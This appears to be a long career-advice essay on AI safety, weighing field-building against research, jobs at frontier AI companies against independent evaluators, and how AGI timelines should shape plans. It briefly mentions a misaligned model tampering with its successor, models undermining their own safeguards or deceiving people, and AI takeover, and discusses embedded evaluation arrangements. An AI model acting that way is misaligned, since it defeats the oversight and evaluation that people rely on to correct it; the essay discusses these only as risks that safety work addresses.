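If the engineer takes her third offer, she will run a training programme and leave the research and policy work to other people. The main argument for this is that a career lasts for decades, while getting somebody to start one may take only weeks. Asya Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, compares spending a short period on direct work with spending it getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their career. The second option almost doubles what you achieve in your lifetime, because you give up a little of your own work and gain nearly all of your friend's.

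Bergal thinks many of the people who would only just get hired at Redwood Research, METR, Anthropic's safety teams and similar organisations would do more good by founding a field-building group or helping set its direction early on. She says this is her intuition and that she has no rigorous way to compare the two options.

She also has a stake in the question. Her team at Coefficient Giving funds this kind of work, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. On the other hand, she once split her time between technical grants and field-building grants, and moved entirely to field-building because she thought it was several times more valuable. (She thinks the opportunities in technical grantmaking have improved a lot since.)

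### What people say brought them in

The multiplier argument fails if recruiting doesn't change people's careers. To find out whether it does, in 2023 Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The team asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any, so answers could include a partner or curiosity. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

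| Influence | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| MATS | 2% |

Bergal warns that the survey has several weaknesses. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations. People answering a funder's survey may also think first of things the funder pays for. The answers mostly cover 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now. MATS ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22, so its 2 percent is weak evidence of its influence today.

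The survey also reached only people who had entered the field or were on their way, so it missed anyone whom a bad university group had put off. An influence can also be important without being necessary. Julian Hazell told Bergal that a grant and a fellowship had made him useful much faster, but that he would probably have found his way into AI governance regardless. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker, guessed that knowing other Oxford students who took AI safety seriously had saved about six months. But Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, which he runs, definitely wouldn't exist without MATS. The survey is good evidence that field-building affects careers, but it doesn't measure how many extra people field-building brings in.

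### When recruiting repays the time

Suppose a year of field-building produces one recruit, who starts useful work two years from now and is 70 percent as productive as the recruiter. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance that she would not have come otherwise. (All these numbers are illustrative.) If work on AI risk can make a difference for T more years, the expected gain, in years of the recruiter's own work, is

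0.5 × 0.7 × (T − 2)

With five years left, the recruiter gives up one year of work and gets 1.05 years in return, which is barely worth it. With three years left she gets 0.35 years, and with ten she gets 2.8. She breaks even at a little under five years.

The next table keeps the five years and changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Years of work gained |
|---|---|
| None | 1.05 |
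| The recruit starts after one year | 1.40 |
| There are three recruits | 3.15 |
| The chance that she would not have come otherwise is 10% | 0.21 |
| She would certainly have come, but six months later | 0.35 |
| She takes a post from someone 85% as good, who leaves the field | 0.16 |

The two-year delay may be too pessimistic. When a reader asked about short timelines, Bergal replied that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved. The most uncertain inputs are the number of people an organiser recruits, which might be ten in a year or none, and the chance that those people would not have come otherwise, which nobody has measured properly.

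80,000 Hours uses more favourable numbers for BlueDot Impact, which has a staff of seven. Its courses have reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. If the courses made each of those 1,000 people 10 percent more likely to join, BlueDot produced the equivalent of about 100 extra careers. Seven people working for five years put in 35 years of work, so each extra career would have to last about four months to make up for the staff's time. If the figure is 1 percent, there are only ten extra careers, and each would have to last three and a half years.

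The 10 percent is an assumption, and even the 1,000 looks odd given McAleese's count of about 1,100 people in the whole field. Even if the field has 3,000 people, a third of them would be BlueDot alumni. Either "AI safety job" is defined broadly here, or many people who take the course were already joining the field. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run the course, wrote in 2024 that people take it because they are already interested, so its organisers can never know what participants would have done without it.

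### What fellowships report

The main route into research is a fellowship, usually a few months of paid work under a mentor. In 2026, 2,000 or more people are expected to finish research fellowships. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also counts 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, with perhaps a few hundred graduates a year in total.

MATS, one of the most prestigious fellowships, says that 80 percent of the alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10 percent co-founded organisations that are still active. Chris Clay reviewed more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and also put the share working in AI safety at around 80 percent. He calls his figure directional because he worked quickly and had no formal definition of working in AI safety.

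That rate is unlikely to hold for all fellows. If 80 percent of 2,000 fellows joined the field, the field would gain 1,600 people in one year, more than McAleese's entire count for 2025. Some fellows were presumably in the field already, and others are counted more than once, since about a fifth of the people in Clay's data had done more than one fellowship. Short and remote programmes probably also send a smaller share of their fellows into the field than MATS does.

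Some people counted as "working on AI safety" don't have a job. When MATS followed up one 2024 group within five months of the programme, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety. But only 6 percent were at technical safety organisations, while 33 percent were doing independent research, 22 percent were studying for a PhD and 17 percent hadn't found work. Many may have found jobs later.

In an earlier survey of alumni from its first four programmes, MATS found that 78 percent of respondents were doing alignment research, 49 percent in jobs or internships and 29 percent independently. Only 46 percent of alumni replied, so the share of all alumni doing alignment research could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of those who didn't reply were doing it, to 90 percent, if all of them were.

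### Why a placement isn't the same as impact

Even an accurate placement rate does not show how many people a programme added to the field. Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 fellows end up in the field, and so do 60 of the 100 best applicants it rejected. If the two groups started out equally able, the programme added 20 people. If half of those 20 took jobs that somebody equally good would otherwise have filled, and the people they displaced left the field, the field gained only ten.

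No programme seems to have published the figure for its rejected applicants. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) checked 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison group of any kind. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Thomas-Walters, a professional evaluator with no ties to the programmes, points out that they are mostly small, young and short of time.

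She is particularly worried by MATS's own finding that 30 percent of the alumni who replied would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen would likely have found another way into alignment research, so MATS may be measuring how well it picks people rather than how much it helps them. When MATS asked its alumni about this, 78 percent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure would be more useful if it separated the two answers.

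Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants the programmes narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected. The comparison would be cheap because the programmes already have the application scores, and anyone can look up careers and publications online. Each programme has too few applicants near the cutoff, so they would have to pool their data, and they would need a legal basis for using it.

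Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that its main goal is to get talented people into the field faster, and that Coefficient Giving has evaluated MATS in detail without publishing the results. He resisted a randomised trial because a worse cohort could waste the time of volunteer mentors, who expect to choose their own fellows. That is a fair objection to a trial, but not to looking up what last year's rejected applicants are doing now. Someone who selects participants for ML4Good, which runs bootcamps, raised the better objection that a programme may exist mainly for its three best participants, while a comparison at the cutoff measures the effect only on its weakest. The comparison would still be better than asking fellows to guess, and ML4Good now plans to make one for its next cohort.

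### Too many beginners of one kind

The field is short of senior researchers, and every beginner needs some of their time. In the five-year example, suppose the recruit takes up a fifth of a mentor's year, and the mentor is as productive as the recruiter. The recruit had a 50 percent chance of needing a mentor anyway, so the expected loss is a tenth of a year of the mentor's work. This lowers the gain from 1.05 years to 0.95, and the recruiter would have contributed more by continuing their own work.

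Programmes also train mostly researchers. 80,000 Hours reports an estimated 2,000 or so research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows in everything else. Even in a fellowship for organisers of university groups, most participants have gone on to pursue research. Clay completed a selective fellowship before university, then spent six months applying for others without success. He later found more than 20 full-time fellowships, of which only three were for people who didn't want to be researchers.

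Clay argues that the field loses people whose best skill isn't research. Somebody who is better at research than 94 percent of people won't get a research fellowship, but she might be better than 99 percent at government work and never learn that anyone wanted her for it. Meanwhile, former researchers fill many of the policy and management jobs, using what may be their second-best skill.

One person who hires for a technical team would rather teach a researcher to manage than hire an MBA, who might never understand the work well enough to set its priorities. That seems right for someone who leads researchers, but it isn't a reason to train a lobbyist or a head of finance as a researcher first.

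Programmes have begun to respond. MATS (2026) added a track for founders and field-builders to its autumn fellowship, which was due to end on 4 December, so it's too early to know what its fellows will do afterwards. The engineer should ask her friend whom the new programme would train. A course for experienced managers or policy staff would be harder to fill than another for junior researchers, who are already the largest group of newcomers, but it would probably do more good per graduate.

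### Recruits who end up building AI

Some people who train in AI safety go on to make AI more capable. In the survey of MATS's first four programmes, about 35 respondents had alignment jobs or internships and one worked on capabilities, though MATS later disclosed two more who had replied late. In the discussion of Bergal's post, someone from MATS gave a newer ratio of eight alumni in safety jobs to one in capabilities. The ratio may have worsened, or the survey may have missed people who were reluctant to answer. Clay estimated that 4.5 percent of the fellows he looked at worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

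One defence is that the safety field is small. Suppose 10,000 people are making AI more capable and 1,000 are working on safety, and a programme sends 500 people into each. Capabilities work grows by 5 percent and safety work by 50 percent, so the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. On these numbers, one extra safety researcher makes up for ten extra capabilities researchers. The person from MATS thought one might make up for a hundred. By either standard, a programme that sends eight people into safety for each one it loses to capabilities is doing very well.

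This arithmetic holds only if safety recruits do work that makes AI safer without also speeding it up. One reader doubted both conditions, arguing that methods that keep today's models well behaved make them more useful, and might fail on much more capable ones. Averages can also hide a rare recruit who makes an enormous difference. Another reader argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to get people thinking about existential risk. If so, field-building may have done more harm than good so far.

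Bergal replies that anyone who blames field-building for the companies should also credit it with the movement that has spent years preparing for the risks. She thinks a world without either would have reached the same dangers a little later and understood them less. She adds that so much money now goes into AI that a few more recruits can hardly speed it up. Her second point is stronger, because nobody can test the first, and a newcomer to an industry of many thousands of people plainly matters less than the founder of one of its first companies.

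Habryka, who runs LessWrong, also defended the movement's record, but he thinks some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. His rough test is whether a programme sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or for helping others understand what is happening. A field-builder can use that test to choose which employers to invite to a careers fair.

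### Bad introductions

Rapid growth may also change what people in the field believe. MATS has acknowledged that training programmes could bring in too many people who are naive or defer to others. Its mentors increasingly choose fellows more for their ability to carry out research than for their grasp of the larger arguments about risk. That makes sense for a mentor who needs an experiment done, but such fellows may be less able to tell which experiments matter.

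Bergal mentions other harms, such as misrepresenting the main ideas to a wide audience and giving influence to people who go on to abuse it, like Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and effective altruism donor who was later convicted of fraud. Her best guess is that the benefits have outweighed these harms, though she doesn't argue for this in detail.

80,000 Hours thinks it's fairly rare for someone to give up on AI safety after one bad impression, and that people usually notice when advice doesn't suit them, but it admits that people who never got involved are hard to survey. Some who did get involved were discouraged. One respondent to the MATS survey called the experience slightly negative and said it left them feeling they had no place in the community.

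Newcomers may also start too late to contribute to research. One of Bergal's readers guessed that half of the people who start studying or working on AI safety in the next year will never do research as well as AI systems. Habryka replied that most of the good that people do in this field doesn't come from their research. The first reader agreed that the worry applies much less to policy and communications, but said that people who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators. If the first reader's guess is even roughly right, it is another reason to recruit fewer junior researchers and more people for other work.

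### Doing some of each

Bergal asked two people at Redwood Research, which does technical safety research. Its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, didn't know how many of the people safety organisations are now hiring could found or shape a field-building group, but thought anyone who could should strongly consider it. He compared MATS with Redwood as ways of getting more technical research done. He found it very unclear which had worked better, but considered MATS at least competitive, and said a rule of thumb against joining it in its early days would have been badly wrong. This is a real concession from someone who chose to run a research organisation instead. But MATS is one of the field's great successes, and most new programmes will do less well.

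Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, also thinks people undervalue field-building, but he puts more emphasis on researchers doing some of it alongside their research. A working researcher can tell a student which problems are open this month and provide the mentoring that the field lacks. A few hours may be enough to recruit someone. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood, thinks he probably got his job there because of a conversation with Shlegeris in a hot tub at a student retreat.

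Starting with direct work is also safer for the researcher because, according to 80,000 Hours, people generally find it easier to move from direct work into field-building than the other way. Someone who isn't sure could mentor two students or run a weekend workshop, and would learn quite quickly whether she was good at it.

Part-time help isn't enough to run a programme, though, because somebody has to find the building, read the applications and deal with a mentor who stops answering emails. Organisations struggle to fill those jobs, and the engineer has been offered one. If her friend's programme would train people the field lacks, has mentors ready and won't start without her, running it is probably worth more than a typical research post, provided she expects to have at least five years. If it would be one more course for beginners, she could take the research job and offer to teach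 on the course.

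## Should people worried about AI risk work inside AI companies?

An engineer working on AI risk could join a research team at a nonprofit, a university or one of the companies building the most advanced AI. She might run similar experiments at any of them, but her employer will determine which models she can study, who acts on her results and how much she can tell the public.

80,000 Hours revised its 2023 advice to be more cautious about jobs at AI companies, because the events of the following year had made it more concerned (Koehler 2024, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*). Its overall view became "it's complicated", with the answer depending on the role and the company. It still recommends some of these jobs, because a lot of important safety, governance and security work happens inside the companies. The page describes the industry as of summer 2024, long before the Hugging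 Face break-in.

### What the companies have

In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, the academics Chandar and Frazier (2026) write that staff at the leading companies use models months ahead of the public ones. They cite OpenAI's finding that AI agents do 3.1 days of work for every day its median researcher works. A safety researcher outside these companies may therefore spend months on a fault that the newest model no longer has, or miss one that has just appeared.

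Money alone wouldn't give outside researchers the same resources as researchers inside AI companies. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) compares a 36-hour research run inside a company, which uses 31 million tokens, with the roughly 3 million tokens a $200-a-month subscriber can use in the same time. Any nonprofit could afford the 31 million tokens, which would cost about $1,250 at list prices, but outsiders can't buy access to models the company doesn't sell.

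Insiders also see a model while it is still in training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier. Some of the worst risks may come from a company's own use of a model before release. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with its successor.

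A researcher at an AI company who finds a fault in a model can show it to the people training it the same day, while an outsider has to publish the finding and hope they act on it. The company researcher may also have a say in a crisis. Parekh relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their strongest internal models are safe to release. Some of the debate is about whether to train new ones at all. In a meeting on that question, one researcher whom the executives trust could matter more than years of outside papers, but she would have to earn that trust before the crisis.

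The companies also pay best, and an employee worried about AI risk can give much of the money away. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a recruiter asking whether he would pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had. But an employee who plans to donate shares still has a reason to want their price to rise.

### The case against joining

The most direct objection is that someone worried about AI risk would be helping to build what she fears. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that no company has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than people, that the leading ones spend most of their resources making models more capable, and that one extra researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. If her team did discover something important, a contract might forbid her to take it elsewhere. That would be a serious drawback,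 because a safety method only reduces the risk from companies that use it. Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) reports that tech companies have been publishing less research as competition has grown.

She would also lend the company some credibility. A respected safety team helps a company persuade legislators that it doesn't need stricter rules. This matters much more for a famous professor than for an unknown engineer.

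Someone who joins an AI company to reduce risk may also come to see things as her employer does. Yoshua Bengio makes the strongest recent appeal to leave in his open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he writes that he played down warnings about AI for years because he wanted to go on doing work he loved. Bengio was a university professor at the time, so this can happen without a company salary, though a salary and shares surely make it worse. In *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios 2026), a financial adviser says that even engineers with a lot of stock often worry about their fortunes changing, which may make them slow to resign.

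Besides warning about AI, Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that tries to build AI that is safe by design. He says it lacks time and people like his readers. Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to it, so someone who took his advice might have a well-funded place to work.

Chandar and Frazier worry most about the people whom companies take from everywhere else, and fear that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern AI. Some of their colleagues have left Stanford and the University of Texas for what the two call the "Silicon Tower". Companies used to let established academics keep a part-time university post, which softened the loss. One New York University academic told Fortune (2025) that such arrangements had become rarer, though other professors saw no change. Universities can't outbid companies, and *Academia and the "AI Brain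 Drain"* advises them not to compete on salary.

Losing one employee hurts a small watchdog even more. One person is about 3 percent of METR's 35 staff in mid-2026 and less than 0.02 percent of Anthropic's roughly 5,600. Influence isn't proportional to headcount, but METR might have to drop a project after losing one person, while Anthropic could continue with little disruption.

### Safety posts and capabilities posts

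The strength of these arguments depends heavily on the job. People in safety roles test models, study how they work, contain them or protect them from theft. People in capabilities roles make models more powerful. Some jobs do both, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is safer and also easier to sell. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?* says that many roles could reduce the risk of catastrophe, but that some could do substantial harm and that people should probably avoid some roles.

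"Someone else would do it anyway" is a common reply to both kinds of objection. People use it to excuse a capabilities job, and also to argue that taking a safety job achieves little. The earlier example of replaceability helps to test it. She would do 100 units of good in a safety post and the runner-up would do 85, while outside the post she would do 40 and the runner-up 60. For the capabilities post, suppose she would do 20 units of harm and the runner-up 18, and that the runner-up would otherwise do 15 units of harm at a rival company. (All these numbers are invented.)

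| Post | Total if she accepts | Total if she declines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, and the company would hire the runner-up | 160 | 125 | +35 |
| Safety, and the company would leave it empty | 160 | 100 | +60 |
| Capabilities, and the company would hire the runner-up | −35 | 22 | −57 |

The usual excuse for taking the capabilities post is that someone else would do 18 units of harm in it, so the candidate's 20 would add only two. This leaves out the 40 units of good she gives up and the 15 units of harm the runner-up would do after going to the rival. If the safety post would otherwise stay empty, it is false that someone else would do the work. If the company would otherwise spend her salary on another capabilities engineer, who would do 18 units of harm, accepting the safety post is worth 78 units rather than 60.

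Whether a company would leave a job unfilled depends on the job. A company racing its competitors has a strong incentive to fill jobs that bring in revenue, but it can more easily postpone filling a safety job or hold out for a perfect candidate. But 80,000 Hours notes that company jobs can be extremely competitive, so a well-known safety team probably has a good runner-up. A job is more likely to stay unfilled if it is specialised or if executives are ambivalent about having it.

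Her safety work might also help the company release a dangerous model sooner. If the runner-up's work would have the same effect, this harm makes no difference to her decision. If the post would otherwise be empty, she is responsible for all the harm as well as all the good, and should decline if the harm exceeds 60.

A better argument for a capabilities job is that she would learn things she could use in safety later. 80,000 Hours counts company jobs among the best ways to gain skills and connections specific to AI. But two years in the table's capabilities job result in a loss of 114 units. If those years improved her later safety work by 20 units a year, she would need almost six years of that work to make up the loss. She would also have to leave on schedule despite the pay and the drift in her opinions.

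### Staff who objected

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, saying that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Riehl 2026, *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?*). In an interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among the colleagues who stayed, who had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own part of it safe. If he is right, many worried employees are not using the influence that is supposed to justify working there.

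By 12 September, four days after Coxon's announcement, both companies had promised to let outside evaluators in. His resignation may have helped, but the details of the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed the public. Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 had a clearer effect. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his equity. After the terms became public, OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce them.

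People who stay and speak up take risks too. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. According to Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*), two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, including Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*). It did not link the firings to METR.

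OpenAI hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired will talk to evaluators less. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

One person's resignation rarely harms a company much. But if the roughly one-tenth of Anthropic's staff who signed the July letter all threatened to leave over the same decision, the company would find the threat very hard to ignore. Bengio's appeal therefore makes more sense as a call for many people to act together than as advice to one engineer, whose replacement might worry less about AI risk than she does.

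### Outside evaluators with desks inside

In late 2026, the companies began to offer a role between employee and outsider. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was getting employee-like access. Six METR staff have company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions.

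Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November report on the company, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and identify which findings depended on them. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for much of the rest.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). The other two assessors have published their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing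 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models try to undermine their own safeguards, and would anyone notice? | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? |
| Length | Four months, with six staff | Six weeks from early December |
| Redaction | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
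| Other limits on publication | Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What it may disclose about the limits | How redactions and refusals to confirm affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

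The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most worrying term, because Apollo expects some of the worst risks to come from internal use. If Transluce found something alarming in an unreleased model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive an unredacted report, but it couldn't tell the public. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is sensible for a security hole, but it would be a poor reason to withhold evidence that a model is deceiving people.

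Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, republished by MPR News, 2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After the October firings, few people with something awkward to report are likely to try. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

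Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the whole approach. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to company employees, which METR discloses, and that it has no power that Anthropic can't take away. The comparison does fail on power, because a bank can't remove its supervisors, and that is a good argument for putting the access into law. Until then, the public still learns more from a revocable arrangement than from none, and a company that ended it would attract attention.

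For the engineer, a job with an evaluator offers some of an insider's access without company shares, but the company keeps some control over her. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. There are also few such jobs, and she could not fix the problems she found. Working on a company's safety team would give her more influence if the company's leaders acted on the team's findings, so she should ask its members when they last delayed or changed a release. If they can't name a case and METR would hire her, she should probably work there, since METR has said publicly that it can't find enough people.

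## How should uncertainty about when advanced AI arrives change the plan?

The engineer has to choose among her job offers without knowing when AGI will arrive. If it arrives in 2029, this may be the last career decision she makes that affects AI risk, but if it arrives in 2045, she has time to try all three kinds of work.

### What to do early and what to leave for later

In a 2014 paper for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord asked when an hour of work on existential risk does the most good. Of the five factors he described, only one favours waiting. He called it nearsightedness, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how to prevent it. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then learn that the danger came from another kind, that ordinary AI researchers would have fixed the problem anyway, or that policy mattered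 more. She would have wasted less effort by starting later.

The other four factors favour starting early. Course setting means working out what the field should be doing, and a change of direction helps more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement, such as taking a degree or gaining political influence, pays off for longer if done early. Growth covers anything that produces more labour later. Ord thought that an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of other people's work. Serial depth is the need to do some things in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord was least sure about this factor, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

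He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was real or would attract academics to it.

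This advice depended on the forecasts of the time. Surveyed experts had given a median of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, and the leading researchers among them had given 2050, so Ord was planning for 25 to 35 years. His own median for a very advanced form of AI is now 2038, so by his reasoning much of the research he wanted to postpone should now be done. Growth also has less time to compound. At 3 percent a year after inflation, money doubles in about 23 years but grows by only a little over 40 percent in 12 years.

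It is hard to tell whether the paper's advice was right for its decade. When the EA Forum promoted the paper again in 2026, one reader replied that the movement still lacks the talent and power that big problems demand, and that it has several times drained people and money from good sources of growth. Benjamin Todd's recollections instead support starting direct work early. He said in a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours that the organisation told its readers in about 2016 that it was a good time to start working on AI, and that those who did are now often very senior in nonprofits and safety teams. He is less likely to have heard from people who started early and did not succeed. Still, those who did succeed gained influence by doing the work, so direct work and self-improvement overlap more than the paper suggests.

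### How likely a date is, and how much you could change

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, separates the probability that AI arrives on a given date from leverage, which is how much a given effort would achieve if it did. The value of planning for a date depends on the product of the two. If you think an early date is 20 percent likely and a later one 40 percent, but you could do three times as much good in the early case, then planning for the early date is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and planning for the later one is worth 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. In this example, the early date is the better one to plan for even though it is less likely.

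Taylor and MacAskill compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The usual argument for focusing on the earliest date is that fewer people will have worked on the problem by then and an AI takeover is more likely. They reply that the value of preventing a takeover depends on how good the future would be afterwards, which also varies with the date. To estimate how good it would be, each guessed the chances that a world that avoids a takeover would also avoid going badly wrong in other ways.

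| Chance of each, given those above it | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group takes control of nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with everyone else | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
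| All four | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

By Taylor's figures, the future is worth 29 percent more if advanced AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027, and 54 percent more by MacAskill's. They round this to between 30 and 50 percent. So a researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would have more leverage in the 2027 case only if she could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Both rate 2045 as worse than 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by then.

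Taylor and MacAskill say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. Most of the gap comes from the last two guesses, about values and reflection, which are the hardest to check. The method is more useful than the result. A gap of 30 to 50 percent is also small compared with how much more people can do at some dates than at others, which may be several-fold.

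That is why the note gives researchers and funders different advice. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well be able to reduce the risk one and a half times as much in the early case as in the late one, because the field will be short of people rather than money. A funder probably can't, because there would be no time to spend tens of billions of dollars well. By 2035, grant recipients could have grown, and there might also be a long period in which funders could pay for the work of human-level AI researchers that people still controlled. Taylor and MacAskill put the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25 percent a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources two to six times.

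When the note came out in January 2026, the end of 2027 was almost two years away, and now it is about one year away. Someone who needs six months to find a job and another six to learn it can do almost nothing about that scenario.

The note also separates work against takeover from work on making the future better if there is no takeover, for instance by preventing an AI-assisted coup. The second kind is wasted if AIs take over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone could improve the future by 10 units, and that takeover is 40 percent likely if AI comes early and 20 percent likely if it comes late. Their work is worth 6 units in the early case and 8 in the late one. So the higher risk of takeover in the early case is a reason for people working against takeover to plan for early dates, but a reason for people improving the future to plan for later ones. Taylor and MacAskill tentatively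 suggest that the second group should plan for something like 2045, though they are unsure how much anyone could improve the future by then. People would understand the problems better by that time, but today's AI safety community would probably have less influence over whoever was building the systems.

### Whether to take a master's degree first

Trevor Levin of Coefficient Giving applies the same reasoning in *Timelines to what?* (2026) to someone considering a master's in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make her 40 percent more effective in each year of work until the end of 2036, after which the rest of her experience would matter more. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the options tie, because she could work seven years at her normal level without the degree or five years at 1.4 times that level with it.

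This calculation treats a median as a deadline. Levin thinks it is better to ask when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, since some will come before the key technical milestones and some after. He takes rough estimates of the share of these decisions in each period from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, then weights them by how much difference one person's work could make in that period.

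| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage weight | Share × weight | Share of the weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13 | 13% |

Without the weights, starting work now scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. Getting the degree first means missing the first period, but it scores slightly more, at 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. (The last period adds the same to both options.) With the weights, starting now scores higher, by about 87 to 61. Levin gives early work a high weight because few people are working on the problem yet, and because it is easier to tailor work to a situation when you know which companies, countries and leaders are involved. He is on leave from his own master's degree and probably won't go back.

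Levin says the weights may be "totally wrong". He adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal 2024 Coefficient Giving survey. But the early weight can be well below 3 and still favor starting now over the degree. If the weight is w, starting now scores 15w + 45 before rescaling and the degree scores 63, so they tie when w is 1.2. Starting now therefore scores higher than this degree for anyone who thinks work before 2029 is at least a quarter more valuable than work in the following years. The weight on the years after 2036 doesn't affect the choice.

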